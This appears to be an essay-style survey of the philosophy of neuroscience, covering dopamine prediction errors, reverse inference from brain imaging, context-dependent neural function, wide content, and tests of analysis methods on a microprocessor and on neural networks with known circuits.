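Blocking had already suggested to psychologists that animals learn from errors, and these findings did not establish it beyond doubt. Nicholas Mackintosh had proposed in 1975 that blocking happens because animals learn to ignore a cue that adds no new information. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues ran a version of Kamin's experiment in which they used light to switch on rats' dopamine cells at the moment of an expected reward. The rats then did learn about the added cue. This is good evidence that an artificial error signal can cause learning, though a follower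 of Mackintosh could reply that the surprise made the rats attend to the cue.

The model also contains a step that did not come from neuroscience. To keep track of time, it treats the light as a series of separate signals, one for each moment after the light comes on, each with its own adjustable weight. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain represents a stimulus over such periods. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a different theory, in which animals work backwards from a reward to its likely causes. The recordings have narrowed the choice of theories, but researchers still disagree about which algorithm the cells help carry out.

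### Coltheart's challenge

Milner's tests of Molaison and Schultz's recordings did not use brain scanners. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of nerve cell activity, spread through psychology in the 1990s. In 2006 the psychologist Max Coltheart asked whether any result from such imaging had helped decide between rival psychological theories. He examined several possible examples, concluded that none had, and invited his colleagues to offer a better one.

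Max Coltheart accepted evidence from damaged brains, and built much of his own work on patients who had lost particular parts of the ability to read. But in 2004 he claimed that no facts about brain activity could confirm or refute a theory of how the mind processes information, just as we can't learn anything about a computer's software by studying its hardware. The hundred-step argument, which relies on how slowly neurons fire, is a counterexample if it excludes even one such theory. His 2006 challenge is narrower and harder to answer, because it concerns only what brain imaging had achieved by then.

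A theory of reading might include the steps "identify the letters" and "look up the word". It yields no prediction about blood oxygen without an assumption that connects these steps to places in the brain. Richard Henson argued in 2005 that behavioural evidence needs such assumptions too. For example, the theory yields no prediction about how long people take to read a word unless we assume that extra steps take extra time. Henson suggested that if two tasks produce different patterns of activity across regions, and not just more or less activity in the same ones, then at least one mental process differs between them. This inference is often reasonable, but it fails if the brain has two systems that do the same job, as Price and Friston suggested.

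One of the better answers to Coltheart comes from research on repetition. According to one theory, repetition helps people remember something because they take it in slightly differently each time, which gives them more ways to find it later. Gui Xue and colleagues tested this in 2010 by showing people in a scanner the same faces or words several times. The theory seems to imply that the best-remembered items should have produced the most varied patterns of activity, but the patterns were more alike for the items that people later remembered. A defender of the theory can reply that the variation is in the meaning or context a person attaches to a word, which a scanner may not register. The result should still lower our confidence in the theory. Coltheart asked for data that distinguish between theories, and if such data must leave the losing side no possible reply, most behavioural experiments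 would not qualify either.

### Sketches or complete explanations

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that even a true psychological theory does not explain behaviour on its own. This goes further than saying that neural evidence helps to test psychological theories. Psychologists often explain an ability by functional analysis, breaking it down into simpler abilities and showing how they work together. To explain blocking, for example, they may describe a rat that predicts food, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts its expectations. Piccinini and Craver hold that such an analysis is an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce something. The analysis of blocking describes activities but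 leaves out most of the entities that carry them out.

Their main argument is that the two kinds of description constrain each other. If nothing in the rat's brain can compare a prediction with an outcome, the analysis is false, however well it fits the behaviour. A psychologist who says the rat makes this comparison is therefore committed to a claim about mechanisms, and filling in the missing parts will turn the sketch into a full explanation.

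Daniel Weiskopf replied in the same year that psychological models can be complete as they stand. The parts of a good model need not match separate parts of the brain, since the comparison may be spread over many regions that also do other things. Lawrence Shapiro, who devised the test with the corkscrews, also defends the independence of functional explanation, though he does not think it depends on multiple realisability. Those who defend this independence can distinguish evidence from explanation. Finding cells that signal prediction errors makes us more confident that rats use such errors. But if we were already sure of this, learning which cells signal them might not help us understand why the rat ignored the sound.

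Piccinini and Craver can accept that a mechanism's parts may be scattered. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers recognise mechanisms at many levels, and that no level is more mechanistic than the others. But if any set of cells that together make a comparison counts as a part, a true functional analysis already describes a mechanism, and the question is how much more detail an explanation needs.

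Whether a psychological explanation needs facts about the brain depends on what we are trying to explain. Baron observes that the physics of a ball in flight plays very little role in understanding tennis. Similarly, the idea of a prediction error explains why a rat that already expects food learns nothing about an added sound, and mentioning dopamine adds little. But in 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues reported that patients with Parkinson's disease learned more from good outcomes when they had taken medication that raises dopamine, and more from bad outcomes when they had not. Nobody could explain this result without knowing what the drug does in the brain. So Piccinini and Craver are right that a functional analysis is true only if something in the brain does what the analysis describes, but it does not follow that every explanation is incomplete until we know what that something is.

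### Which science should come first

Patricia Churchland argued in *Neurophilosophy* (1986) that psychology and neuroscience should develop together, each correcting the other, a process she called the co-evolution of theories. Psychologists tell neuroscientists which abilities need a neural explanation, and neuroscientists may find that what psychologists treated as one ability is really several, as happened with memory. She thought the psychology that neuroscientists eventually reduce might look very different from the psychology of her time, and that some familiar concepts might not survive. Bandura would have resisted that last suggestion, but he could have accepted most of her advice about research, since psychologists can pursue their own theories and still revise them when the brain turns out not to work as they had supposed.

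Research on prediction errors largely followed this pattern. Psychologists found blocking, Sutton and Barto turned its explanation into an algorithm, and neuroscientists used the algorithm to interpret their recordings. The work then returned to behaviour when Montague and two co-authors (1996) used an earlier version of the dopamine model to predict how people would choose between cards. David Badre of Brown University told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that ideas from this kind of learning theory had since been highly influential in the field.

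John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, that neuroscientists had come to neglect the psychological study of behaviour. New techniques let them switch groups of cells on and off, and many assumed that finding the cells on which a behaviour depends amounts to understanding it. Krakauer and colleagues wanted researchers to begin with careful experiments on the behaviour, so that they know what the cells are supposed to explain. One of their examples was the slow movement of people with Parkinson's disease. In 2007 Pietro Mazzoni and colleagues asked patients to reach for a target at set speeds, and found that they were as accurate as healthy people but needed more attempts to produce enough fast movements, as if they were reluctant to make the effort. A neuroscientist who had started from the natural guess that patients slow down to avoid being inaccurate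 would have looked in the brain for the cause of a problem the patients did not have.

The study of reward depends on behaviour even more directly. Schultz (2006), in *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward*, notes that the function of a reward depends mainly on its effects on behaviour, and less on the physics and chemistry of the stimulus than the functions of the senses do. Apple and juice are both rewards because a monkey will work for them, so a physiologist has to watch what the animal does to identify the rewards.

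Krakauer and colleagues' advice is too strict if it means that nobody should record from a brain before the behavioural work is finished. Scoville did not operate on Molaison to test a theory of memory, and Schultz and his colleagues had published many of their recordings by 1993, before anyone had matched them to a learning algorithm. But those recordings would have looked puzzling without the theory of prediction errors, because the same cells responded to juice early in training and later responded to a light instead.

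## Why the function of a component depends on its context

Training changed what made Schultz's dopamine cells fire, so if we described the cells by what triggered them, their function changed too. But if they signal errors in prediction, they did the same job throughout. Many other parts of nervous systems behave differently in different settings, and for most of them nobody has found one description that covers everything they do.

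A component's function is context-dependent when the component contributes to different functions depending on its surroundings. This is the converse of multiple realisability, in which different components serve the same function. People have used both quarters and shell beads as money, but they can also use a quarter to decide who kicks off or to tighten a screw.

A component's context can be the rest of the system (including other cells and the chemicals around them), the task the person or animal is doing, or the environment outside the body. These overlap, because a task normally affects a cell by changing the rest of the nervous system, and the environment usually does too. But experimenters can choose the task without knowing what else it changes in the brain, and some philosophers argue that the environment helps determine what people think even when everything inside them stays the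 same.

### Core and total realisers

C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry signals from damaged tissue towards the spinal cord. Philosophers often say that their firing realises pain, but if somebody kept a C-fibre alive in a dish and made it fire, nobody would be in pain. Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, addresses this with a distinction that Sydney Shoemaker drew in 1981. A *core realiser* is the state of the part that we most readily identify as playing a crucial causal role. A *total realiser* includes the core realiser and enough of the rest of the system to guarantee that the property is present.

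Wilson's example is a blood pressure of 120/80. The core realiser might be a strong heart and clogged arteries, but the same heart and arteries would produce a lower pressure if the person lost a lot of blood. The total realiser is therefore a state of the whole circulatory system. It does not include the oxygen in the room, which the system needs but which is not part of it. The choice of core also depends partly on our question, since a surgeon treating a wound might pick out the volume of blood instead of the arteries.

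Only core realisers can be context-dependent in this sense. Two people with the same total realiser of pain must both be in pain, but if they share only the core realiser, one could be in pain and the other not. Context-dependence is therefore compatible with supervenience. It is a problem for researchers because the parts they record or stimulate are at best core realisers, and they usually know much less about the rest of the total realiser.

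### One ganglion, several rhythms

The best evidence that the rest of the system can change what a cell does comes from the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion. It contains only about 30 nerve cells, and physiologists can identify the same ones in each animal. These and nearby cells produce the fast pyloric rhythm, a slower rhythm that moves the three grinding teeth of the gastric mill, and an even slower one that squeezes the cardiac sac, where the animal stores food.

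Lobsters also release neuromodulators, substances that change, for seconds or minutes, how easily neurons fire and how strongly they affect one another. In 1990 Patsy Dickinson, Charles Mecsas and Eve Marder applied one to the nervous system of a spiny lobster. The rhythms of the gastric mill and the cardiac sac, which had run independently, merged into a single new rhythm. The substance had strengthened the connections between the two groups of neurons that had produced the separate rhythms.

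A cell can also switch from one group to another. Scott Hooper and Maurice Moulins reported in 1989 that after they stimulated a sensory nerve, one cell stopped firing with the pyloric rhythm and began firing with the cardiac sac rhythm. The cell had temporarily lost the electrical properties that helped it produce its own bursts, so it followed signals from the other group. Two years later, Pierre Meyrand, John Simmers and Moulins found a pair of cells that, when active, break up several rhythms and combine their cells into a new one, apparently for swallowing.

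A complete wiring diagram of the ganglion would not show which rhythm a given cell belonged to at a given moment, because it does not include the neuromodulators. This uncertainty adds to the one from the earlier finding that many different circuits can produce the same rhythm. The physiologists could still record individual cells, control which chemicals reached them and explain why a cell changed groups. One description of the cell that left the pyloric rhythm, that it makes a particular muscle contract, is true in both settings, although the contraction is part of a different movement in each.

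### Brain regions that serve many tasks

Researchers cannot record every cell in a human brain, so most of the evidence that its parts have several functions comes from scans of whole regions. In *Neural reuse* (2010), Anderson collected 1,469 experiments in 11 domains, including vision, language, mathematics, emotion and holding back an action. Each compared brain activity during a task with activity during a control task. For example, comparing reading words with looking at meaningless shapes should remove most of the activity due merely to seeing.

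Anderson divided the cortex into 998 small regions, of which 968 were active in at least one experiment. Of these, 889 (92%) were active in two or more of the 11 domains, and the average was 4.3 domains. When he used 66 larger regions instead, the average rose to 9.1.

He explains this by reuse. When a new ability evolves or develops, combining existing circuits in a new way often takes fewer resources than building new ones. He distinguishes a circuit's "working", the operation it performs, from its "uses", the abilities that operation contributes to. The left angular gyrus, a brain region, helps people know which of their fingers somebody has touched. When experimenters disrupted it with magnetic pulses, people also became worse at comparing numbers. The same circuit might store items in order, which would help with both tasks.

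The averages probably overstate how much reuse there is. Anderson's experiments contained 10,701 points of activation, or about 11 for each active region, and one point was enough to count a region as serving a domain. If one in ten was false or slightly misplaced, the average region could have gained a domain by mistake. The regions are also large. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion nerve cells, so each region contains about 16 million, and two tasks could activate the same region by using different cells. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found something like this in 2012 in Broca's area, at the front left of the brain. When they examined each person separately instead of averaging across people, they found a patch that responded to language and, next to it, another that responded to many kinds of difficult task.

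If abilities share regions, they should differ in how those regions combine. Anderson and Marcie Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, tested this by identifying which pairs of regions tended to be active together in each domain. They measured the overlap between two domains as twice the number of shared items divided by the total number in both, so 1 means complete overlap. The overlap was 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for pairs. Some gap is expected because there are far more possible pairs than regions, and random networks of the same size gave 0.50 and 0.14. The real networks differed from the random ones in the direction Anderson predicted, but by much less than the first two figures alone suggest.

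### Reverse inference and Broca's area

If a region serves many functions, its activity is weak evidence for any one of them. Researchers still often infer a mental process from activity in a region. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) calls this reverse inference and gives examples. In one, researchers scanned mother rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region that responds to reward, when the rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

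As a deduction this is invalid, just as it is invalid to conclude that it has rained because the street is wet. But a wet street is still some evidence of rain, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence an active region provides. Let L mean that a task engages language and A that the region is active. Then

P(L given A) = P(A given L) × P(L) ÷ [P(A given L) × P(L) + P(A given not L) × P(not L)]

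P(L) is the prior, the probability we gave to language before seeing the scan. Poldrack estimated the other quantities from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between tasks. He examined a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area, which researchers have long associated with speech. The cube was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5%), so activation was about 2.3 times as likely in the language comparisons.

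If we begin undecided, with a prior of 0.5, activation raises the probability of language to

0.191 × 0.5 ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

With a prior of 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.36. Activation has nearly doubled the probability of language, but language is still more likely to be absent than present. The prior is usually low when researchers find activity where they did not expect it, which is when they tend to use reverse inference.

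By the same counts, a lack of activation in the region is also weak evidence. More than 80% of the language comparisons did not activate it, so finding it inactive lowers a prior of 0.5 only to about 0.47.

The result depends on how finely we divide the brain. With a cube 4 millimetres wide, activation was 4.5 times as likely in language comparisons as in others, which would raise a prior of 0.2 to 0.53. With a 40-millimetre cube, the ratio fell to 1.7. Broca's area as anatomists commonly draw it has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so a report of only "activity in Broca's area" is rather weak evidence that a task involves language. The figures also depend on the database, whose comparisons are not a random sample of what people do with their brains, and whose label "language" covered everything from recognising letters to parsing sentences.

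A larger database does not remove the difficulty. Poldrack later stressed that we need to know how often a region is active in general, because activity in a region that responds to many mental processes is weak evidence for any one of them. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth, a database compiled automatically from thousands of published articles, to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain, is selective for pain. Tal Yarkoni, who had led the work on Neurosynth, objected that they had relied on a measure of how certain we can be that activity there is associated with pain at all. With enough data we can be almost certain of a weak association, so someone with activity in this region may still be very unlikely to be in pain.

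Poldrack advised using smaller regions or sets of regions, and raising the prior by choosing tasks that very probably engage the process and by checking people's behaviour. This is sensible, but much of the evidence then comes from behaviour. If response times already make it 90% likely that a task engages language, activity in the 20-millimetre cube raises the probability only to about 95%.

### More general functions, or functions in context

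Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested in 2005 that brain regions may seem to have many functions because psychologists describe those functions too narrowly. Their example was a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that some researchers call the visual word form area. It responds when people read, but also when they name pictures or colours or read Braille. Price and Friston proposed that it integrates sensory information with movement, which all these tasks require. If every region had one such general function, activity in a region would always mean that it was performing that function.

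Klein, in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012), objects that the general function may be too vague to be interesting. In a diesel lorry, the pistons normally use the force of burning fuel to drive the wheels. When the driver switches on the engine brake, the wheels drive the pistons, which compress air and slow the lorry. The only description that covers both roles is something like "affects the lorry's speed", which is true of almost everything under the bonnet. Most of the cortex likewise does something that one could call sensorimotor integration. If nearly every task engages a function, its prior probability is already close to 1, so we learn almost nothing from seeing the region active.

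Klein accepts that general descriptions are sometimes informative. Many computer programs use the same routine to convert a signal into its component frequencies, some to compress pictures and others to process sound, and that description is precise in both cases. "Signals errors in prediction" is a similarly general and precise description of what the dopamine cells do. So Price and Friston's strategy can succeed, but we have no guarantee that every region has a function of this kind.

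Daniel Burnston proposes to keep the specific functions and state the context in which each holds. He has studied area MT, a part of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as detecting motion. Its cells respond to the direction and speed of moving things, but more than 90% of them also respond to how far away an object is, and many do so even when nothing moves. Because the same cells do both, one cannot divide the area into a part for motion and a part for depth. Burnston would say that MT represents motion in some displays and depth in others, and that this list may grow.

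One worry is that a list can never be wrong if we can always add to it. Burnston replies that the list still distinguishes MT from other areas, since neighbouring V4 also responds to motion and depth but in different displays. The list also guides research, because the first hypothesis to test in a new setting is that MT does there what it does elsewhere. This seems right for vision, where the experimenter controls what the monkey sees and can identify the context without relying on what MT is doing. Such a list would help much less with a region whose contexts we could identify only from what the region was doing.

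Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, argues that this variation is compatible with fixed functions. A monkey that sees only stationary objects cannot use MT to detect motion, but MT has not lost the ability, just as someone who is silent has not forgotten how to speak. Barack therefore distinguishes the competence to perform a function from its performance. On his account, MT is always competent to signal both motion and depth, and the context determines which it signals. Burnston replies that we want to know what an area contributes on a particular occasion, and we cannot learn this from a list of its abilities. Barack and Burnston seem to agree about the facts, and their views suit different questions.

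Some contexts may even reverse a region's effect. In 2008 Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge injected a drug into rats' nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. At some sites the injection made the rats eat, and at others it made them behave as if threatened. At many sites in between, the same injection could produce eating in a quiet, familiar cage and fearful behaviour under bright light and loud music. An experimenter who had used only one of these settings would have given the site a function that did not hold in the other.

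### Networks and revised categories

Klein proposes to make reverse inference valid by restricting it to particular contexts. If a region has function F throughout a context, and it is active in a case within that context, then it is performing F. But it is hard to know whether two cases belong to the same context. Some researchers take greater activity for faces than for houses as evidence of a specialised system for faces. Others think that recognising faces and houses are versions of one task, and interpret the same result as a difference in how much work a shared system has to do.

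Klein argues that the relevant context is the network of regions active at the time, so researchers should identify networks before assigning functions to their parts. They can then test whether their divisions between mental processes are sound. In 2010, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues tested several supposed components of self-control by training a program to tell from published patterns of brain activity which component an experiment was meant to isolate. The program could distinguish most of the components, but it did poorly with task switching. Klein suggests that task switching may not belong in a good list of mental processes.

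This is a reason to examine the category, but hardly to drop it yet. Experiments on switching also require people to remember rules and suppress old responses, so the patterns of brain activity may resemble those in other experiments even if switching is a separate process. The scanner might also miss a difference between cells in the same regions. Moving from regions to networks doesn't remove context-dependence, because a network may serve several functions too. If we avoid this by giving each task its own network, our list of networks will merely duplicate our list of tasks.

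Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) use "decoding" to mean classifying mental activity from brain scans, and "ontology" to mean a formal description of the concepts a field assumes and how they are related. The two are connected because a decoder can only choose among the labels it is given. In 2009 Poldrack and two colleagues trained a program on scans of people doing eight tasks. Given a new person's scan, it picked the right task about 80% of the time, compared with one in eight for guessing. But two tasks can differ in many ways, including what people see and whether they press a button, so a program can identify the task without identifying any single mental process. Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes the hope that databases and machine learning will reveal how the brain as a whole divides up its functions. For that,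 researchers would have to connect the tasks in their databases to the processes behind them.

Decoders can now recover much finer detail when the context is narrow. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues scanned three people for 16 hours each while they listened to stories. They used the scans to build a model that predicted how each person's brain would respond to a given sequence of words. To decode a new story, the program used a language model to propose continuations and kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan. The output often gave the gist of the story in different words. When a speaker said that she did not have her driving licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive.

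This is far better than anything one could infer from activity in Broca's area, but Tang and colleagues had fixed most of the context in advance. A decoder built for one person worked barely better than chance on another, and it failed when people silently counted or named animals instead of attending to the story. Tang and Alexander Huth reported in 2025 that they could adapt a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning. In the 2023 study, Tang and colleagues could also recover the story from several separate sets of regions. So the experiments show that information about a story is widely available in the brain, but not what each region does with it.

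Price and Friston expected scans to change the list of mental processes itself, and there has been some progress. In 2021 Elizabeth Beam and colleagues analysed the words and brain locations in more than 18,000 articles. The groupings they derived linked mental functions to brain regions more consistently than an official framework that psychiatric researchers use. Because the words came from psychologists' own articles, the method could rearrange existing concepts but could hardly have discovered a missing one. Psychologists can also revise the list from behaviour, without scans. In 2019 Ian Eisenberg and colleagues gave about 500 people dozens of tasks and questionnaires related to self-control. The task scores had little to do with the questionnaire answers, so psychologists could conclude that "self-control" had been covering more than one thing.

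### Twin Earth, arthritis and narrow content

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave reasons to think that even a decoder that recorded everything inside a person's head could not determine what the person was thinking about.

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H2O that looks and tastes the same. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth who is the same inside. (This cannot be exactly true, because human bodies contain a lot of water, but one could tell the story about a metal instead.) When Oscar says "water" he refers to H2O, and his counterpart refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that meanings are not in the head. Others extended the argument from words to thoughts: Oscar's belief that water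 quenches thirst is about H2O, and his counterpart's corresponding belief is about XYZ.

Burge gave an everyday example in 1979. A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the man with the same body and personal history in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including some outside the joints. In that community, what he tells the doctor is true, and he has never had a belief about arthritis in our sense. His beliefs differ between the two cases although nothing inside him does.

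The man in the first case admits that he was wrong about arthritis, rather than telling the doctor that he meant something else. This suggests that he had been trying to think about the same disease as everyone else, which counts against the objection that he also has his own, wider concept and chose the wrong word for it.

If Putnam and Burge are right, the content of many thoughts is *wide*, meaning that it depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Wilson infers that the total realiser of such a thought extends beyond the body. Biologists accept a similar view of fitness, since two physically identical animals can have different chances of survival in different places. Wilson objects to treating the surroundings as a mere background condition and locating the whole realiser inside the head. He argues that one nerve cell's firing could then count as the total realiser of pain, of anxiety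 or of the belief that trees are green, as long as we treated everything else as background.

Internalists accept that Oscar and his counterpart think about different liquids but deny that this difference matters to psychology. Both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and if they secretly changed places, neither would behave differently. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that psychological explanations should therefore use *narrow* content, which the two share. He defined it as a rule that takes a setting and gives a wide content. Oscar's rule gives H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, and so does his counterpart's. Fodor compared wide content with a property that every particle in the universe would gain whenever he turned a coin heads up. The property would be real, but physicists would not need it because it would not affect what the particles did.

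Narrow content is hard to put into words because our words have wide meanings. For example, "the clear liquid in rivers" does not help if "river" means something different on a planet where rivers contain XYZ. It is also doubtful whether a rule of this kind is a content at all, since by itself it does not represent the world as being any particular way. Fodor himself later decided that psychology could do without narrow content, partly because cases like Oscar's are rare.

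Burge argued in 1986 that the science of vision already uses wide content. To explain how the visual system computes the shapes of objects, Marr appealed to facts about our surroundings, such as that most moving things keep their shape. Burge claimed that if a state of the visual system was normally caused by thin shadows in one world and by thin cracks in another, it would represent shadows in the first and cracks in the second. Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 that it could represent the same thing in both, a thin dark line that may be either a shadow or a crack. Segal's reading may well be enough to explain why two people with identical brains make the same movements, but to explain why those movements usually succeed, we also need to know what is actually in their surroundings.

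Only some facts about Anna's memory of her brother's telephone number depend on its context, too. Suppose a woman in another country has a brain just like Anna's, remembers the same digits, and also has a brother with that number. Both women press the same keys, make the same slips and benefit equally from repetition, and a psychologist who studies memory can explain all this without knowing which brother each woman is calling. To explain why Anna reached her own brother rather than the other woman's, we need to know about the telephone network.

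In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond best to small, dark, moving objects, and suggested that the cells detect insects. A frog will also snap at a moving pellet, and it will starve when surrounded by motionless dead flies. Recordings show what makes the cells fire, but physiologists have to study the frog's habitat to learn that small, dark, moving things are usually food there.

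## What standard methods recover from systems whose workings are known

We can see how often the methods of neuroscience give the right answer by applying them to a computer chip, because engineers designed the chip and know what each part is for. Physiologists who disagree about the function of a cell in a frog's eye have no known answer to check against.

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had a similar idea in 2002, when he made fun of his own field by asking how biologists would fix a broken radio. They would get many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles at short range, and record which damaged parts went with which faults. They could end up with a long list of parts a radio needs and still not know how it turns a signal into sound.

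### A processor and three video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the MOS 6502 instead of a radio. This processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, connect. That team's simulation of the chip gives the state of every transistor at every moment.

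Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only their startup.

The researchers knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, such as "add the number in register A to the number in register B". (A register is a small store for one number.) A decoder switches on the parts this instruction needs, an adder produces the sum, and the processor fetches the next instruction. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

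To imitate brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

It would be a mistake to call one of the 186 transistors a "Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does subtraction while starting up. A fault in a transistor that helps with borrowing would then stop only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor's function is to help subtract. If Jonas and Kording had tested a fourth game that also subtracts while starting up, the transistor would no longer have looked specific to Donkey Kong.

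They forced each transistor to stay on rather than removing it. A transistor that is stuck on can disrupt the signals on a wire that other parts share, so some games may have failed because of this disruption even though they didn't need the transistor's normal function.

The other methods had similar problems. Physiologists often plot how a cell's firing varies with some feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at a particular brightness, but none of the five in their examples was directly related to the pixel's brightness. Their activity probably changed from one stage of the game to the next, as the picture did.

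Most pairs of transistors showed little correlation, yet a model that treated a sample of 64 transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch together. Groups of nerve cells show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how the cells interact, but the chip produced it with very simple interactions. Average activity in different areas of the chip also had rhythms like those of brain regions, but these were by-products of the computation.

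Dimensionality reduction summarises thousands of recordings with a few patterns, so that each transistor's activity is roughly a weighted sum of them. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. The clock times the chip's parts whatever they are computing, so finding it reveals little about the computation.

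### Whether the chip is a fair test

Brains differ from processors in ways that may limit the comparison. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, with one type of transistor and very little redundancy, whereas brains evolved, contain hundreds of types of cell, and can often lose a cell without any visible effect. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but point out that many of them should make the chip easier to understand, because it has no randomness and they could record and alter every part.

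The lesion experiment in particular is less worrying for neuroscience because brains differ from the processor in where they store what they have learned. The games are different programs stored in memory and run on the same processor, so we should not expect any part of it to be specific to Donkey Kong. But people store what they learn largely in the connections between their nerve cells, so damage to those connections could be much more selective than damage to a general-purpose chip.

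Neuroscientists also combine methods and start from hypotheses about behaviour. Brenda Milner learned a great deal from one damaged brain because she chose tasks that separated different kinds of memory. Jonas and Kording concede that they would have got further if they had known to look for an adder, or had controlled which instructions the chip was running. Suppose the chip only added numbers. If a damaged chip answered 1 + 2 correctly but gave 0 for 1 + 1, we could infer that it had stopped carrying from the lowest binary column, since only the second sum needs a carry there. Jonas and Kording's experiment is therefore a strong argument against collecting masses of data and hoping an explanation will emerge, but a weaker one against neuroscience as a whole.

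The methods did recover some of the design. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their wiring found a group that holds information between clock ticks and another that controls the registers. Another analysis, which tests whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another, correctly found that the decoder affects the chip's status bits. When the chip ran Pitfall, however, this analysis missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, influences the registers. Jonas and Kording could tell which findings were correct because they already knew how the chip works, but a neuroscientist with the same results from a brain could not.

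### Networks that contain a known program

Researchers can build neural networks whose workings they already know. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that Chris Olah compares interpreting a network to working out the source code of a compiled program. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which makes this comparison literal by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

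One such program computes, at each point in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x. The compiled network first marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions, then averages the marks up to each point. For the text "x a x b" the marks are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Because the researcher knows which components do this, they can check whether a method for finding circuits picks out the same ones. To pass, the method must miss few of the true circuit's connections and include few that don't belong to it. If the true circuit has ten connections and the method returns twelve, nine of them correct, it has missed one and wrongly included three.

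Tracr normally gives each variable in a program its own directions in the compiled network's activations, while a trained network may store several variables in overlapping directions. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on a real language model.

Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic with InterpBench, a set of test networks published in 2024. They trained the networks to follow a known program even under intervention. During training, they ran a network on one input but replaced a component's activation with its value for another input. They then adjusted the weights until the output matched what the program would give after the same change to the corresponding variable. They also trained the components outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, although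 people still designed the circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that tests on particular synthetic tasks do not provide a general way to compare explanations.

The same approach can test methods that look for features instead of circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations. Each was a list of 100 numbers, formed by adding on average 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary. They gave each one a dictionary of the right size and set how many entries it used at a time.

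When every direction was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the directions could be recovered. The other three designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, some directions were active about once in 16 activations and others about once in 300,000. All four designs now accounted for about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well even when most of the directions it has learned are wrong.

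### Networks that have learned nothing

We also know that a network with random weights has not learned anything, so a method that finds a learned concept in one is wrong. This control takes much less work than building a network around a program, but it can only catch false discoveries, so a method that never found anything would pass.

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon that seemed to respond. Scanners measure thousands of small volumes at once, and if each of 10,000 volumes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a test by accident, about ten will pass. The salmon's apparent response disappears when the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

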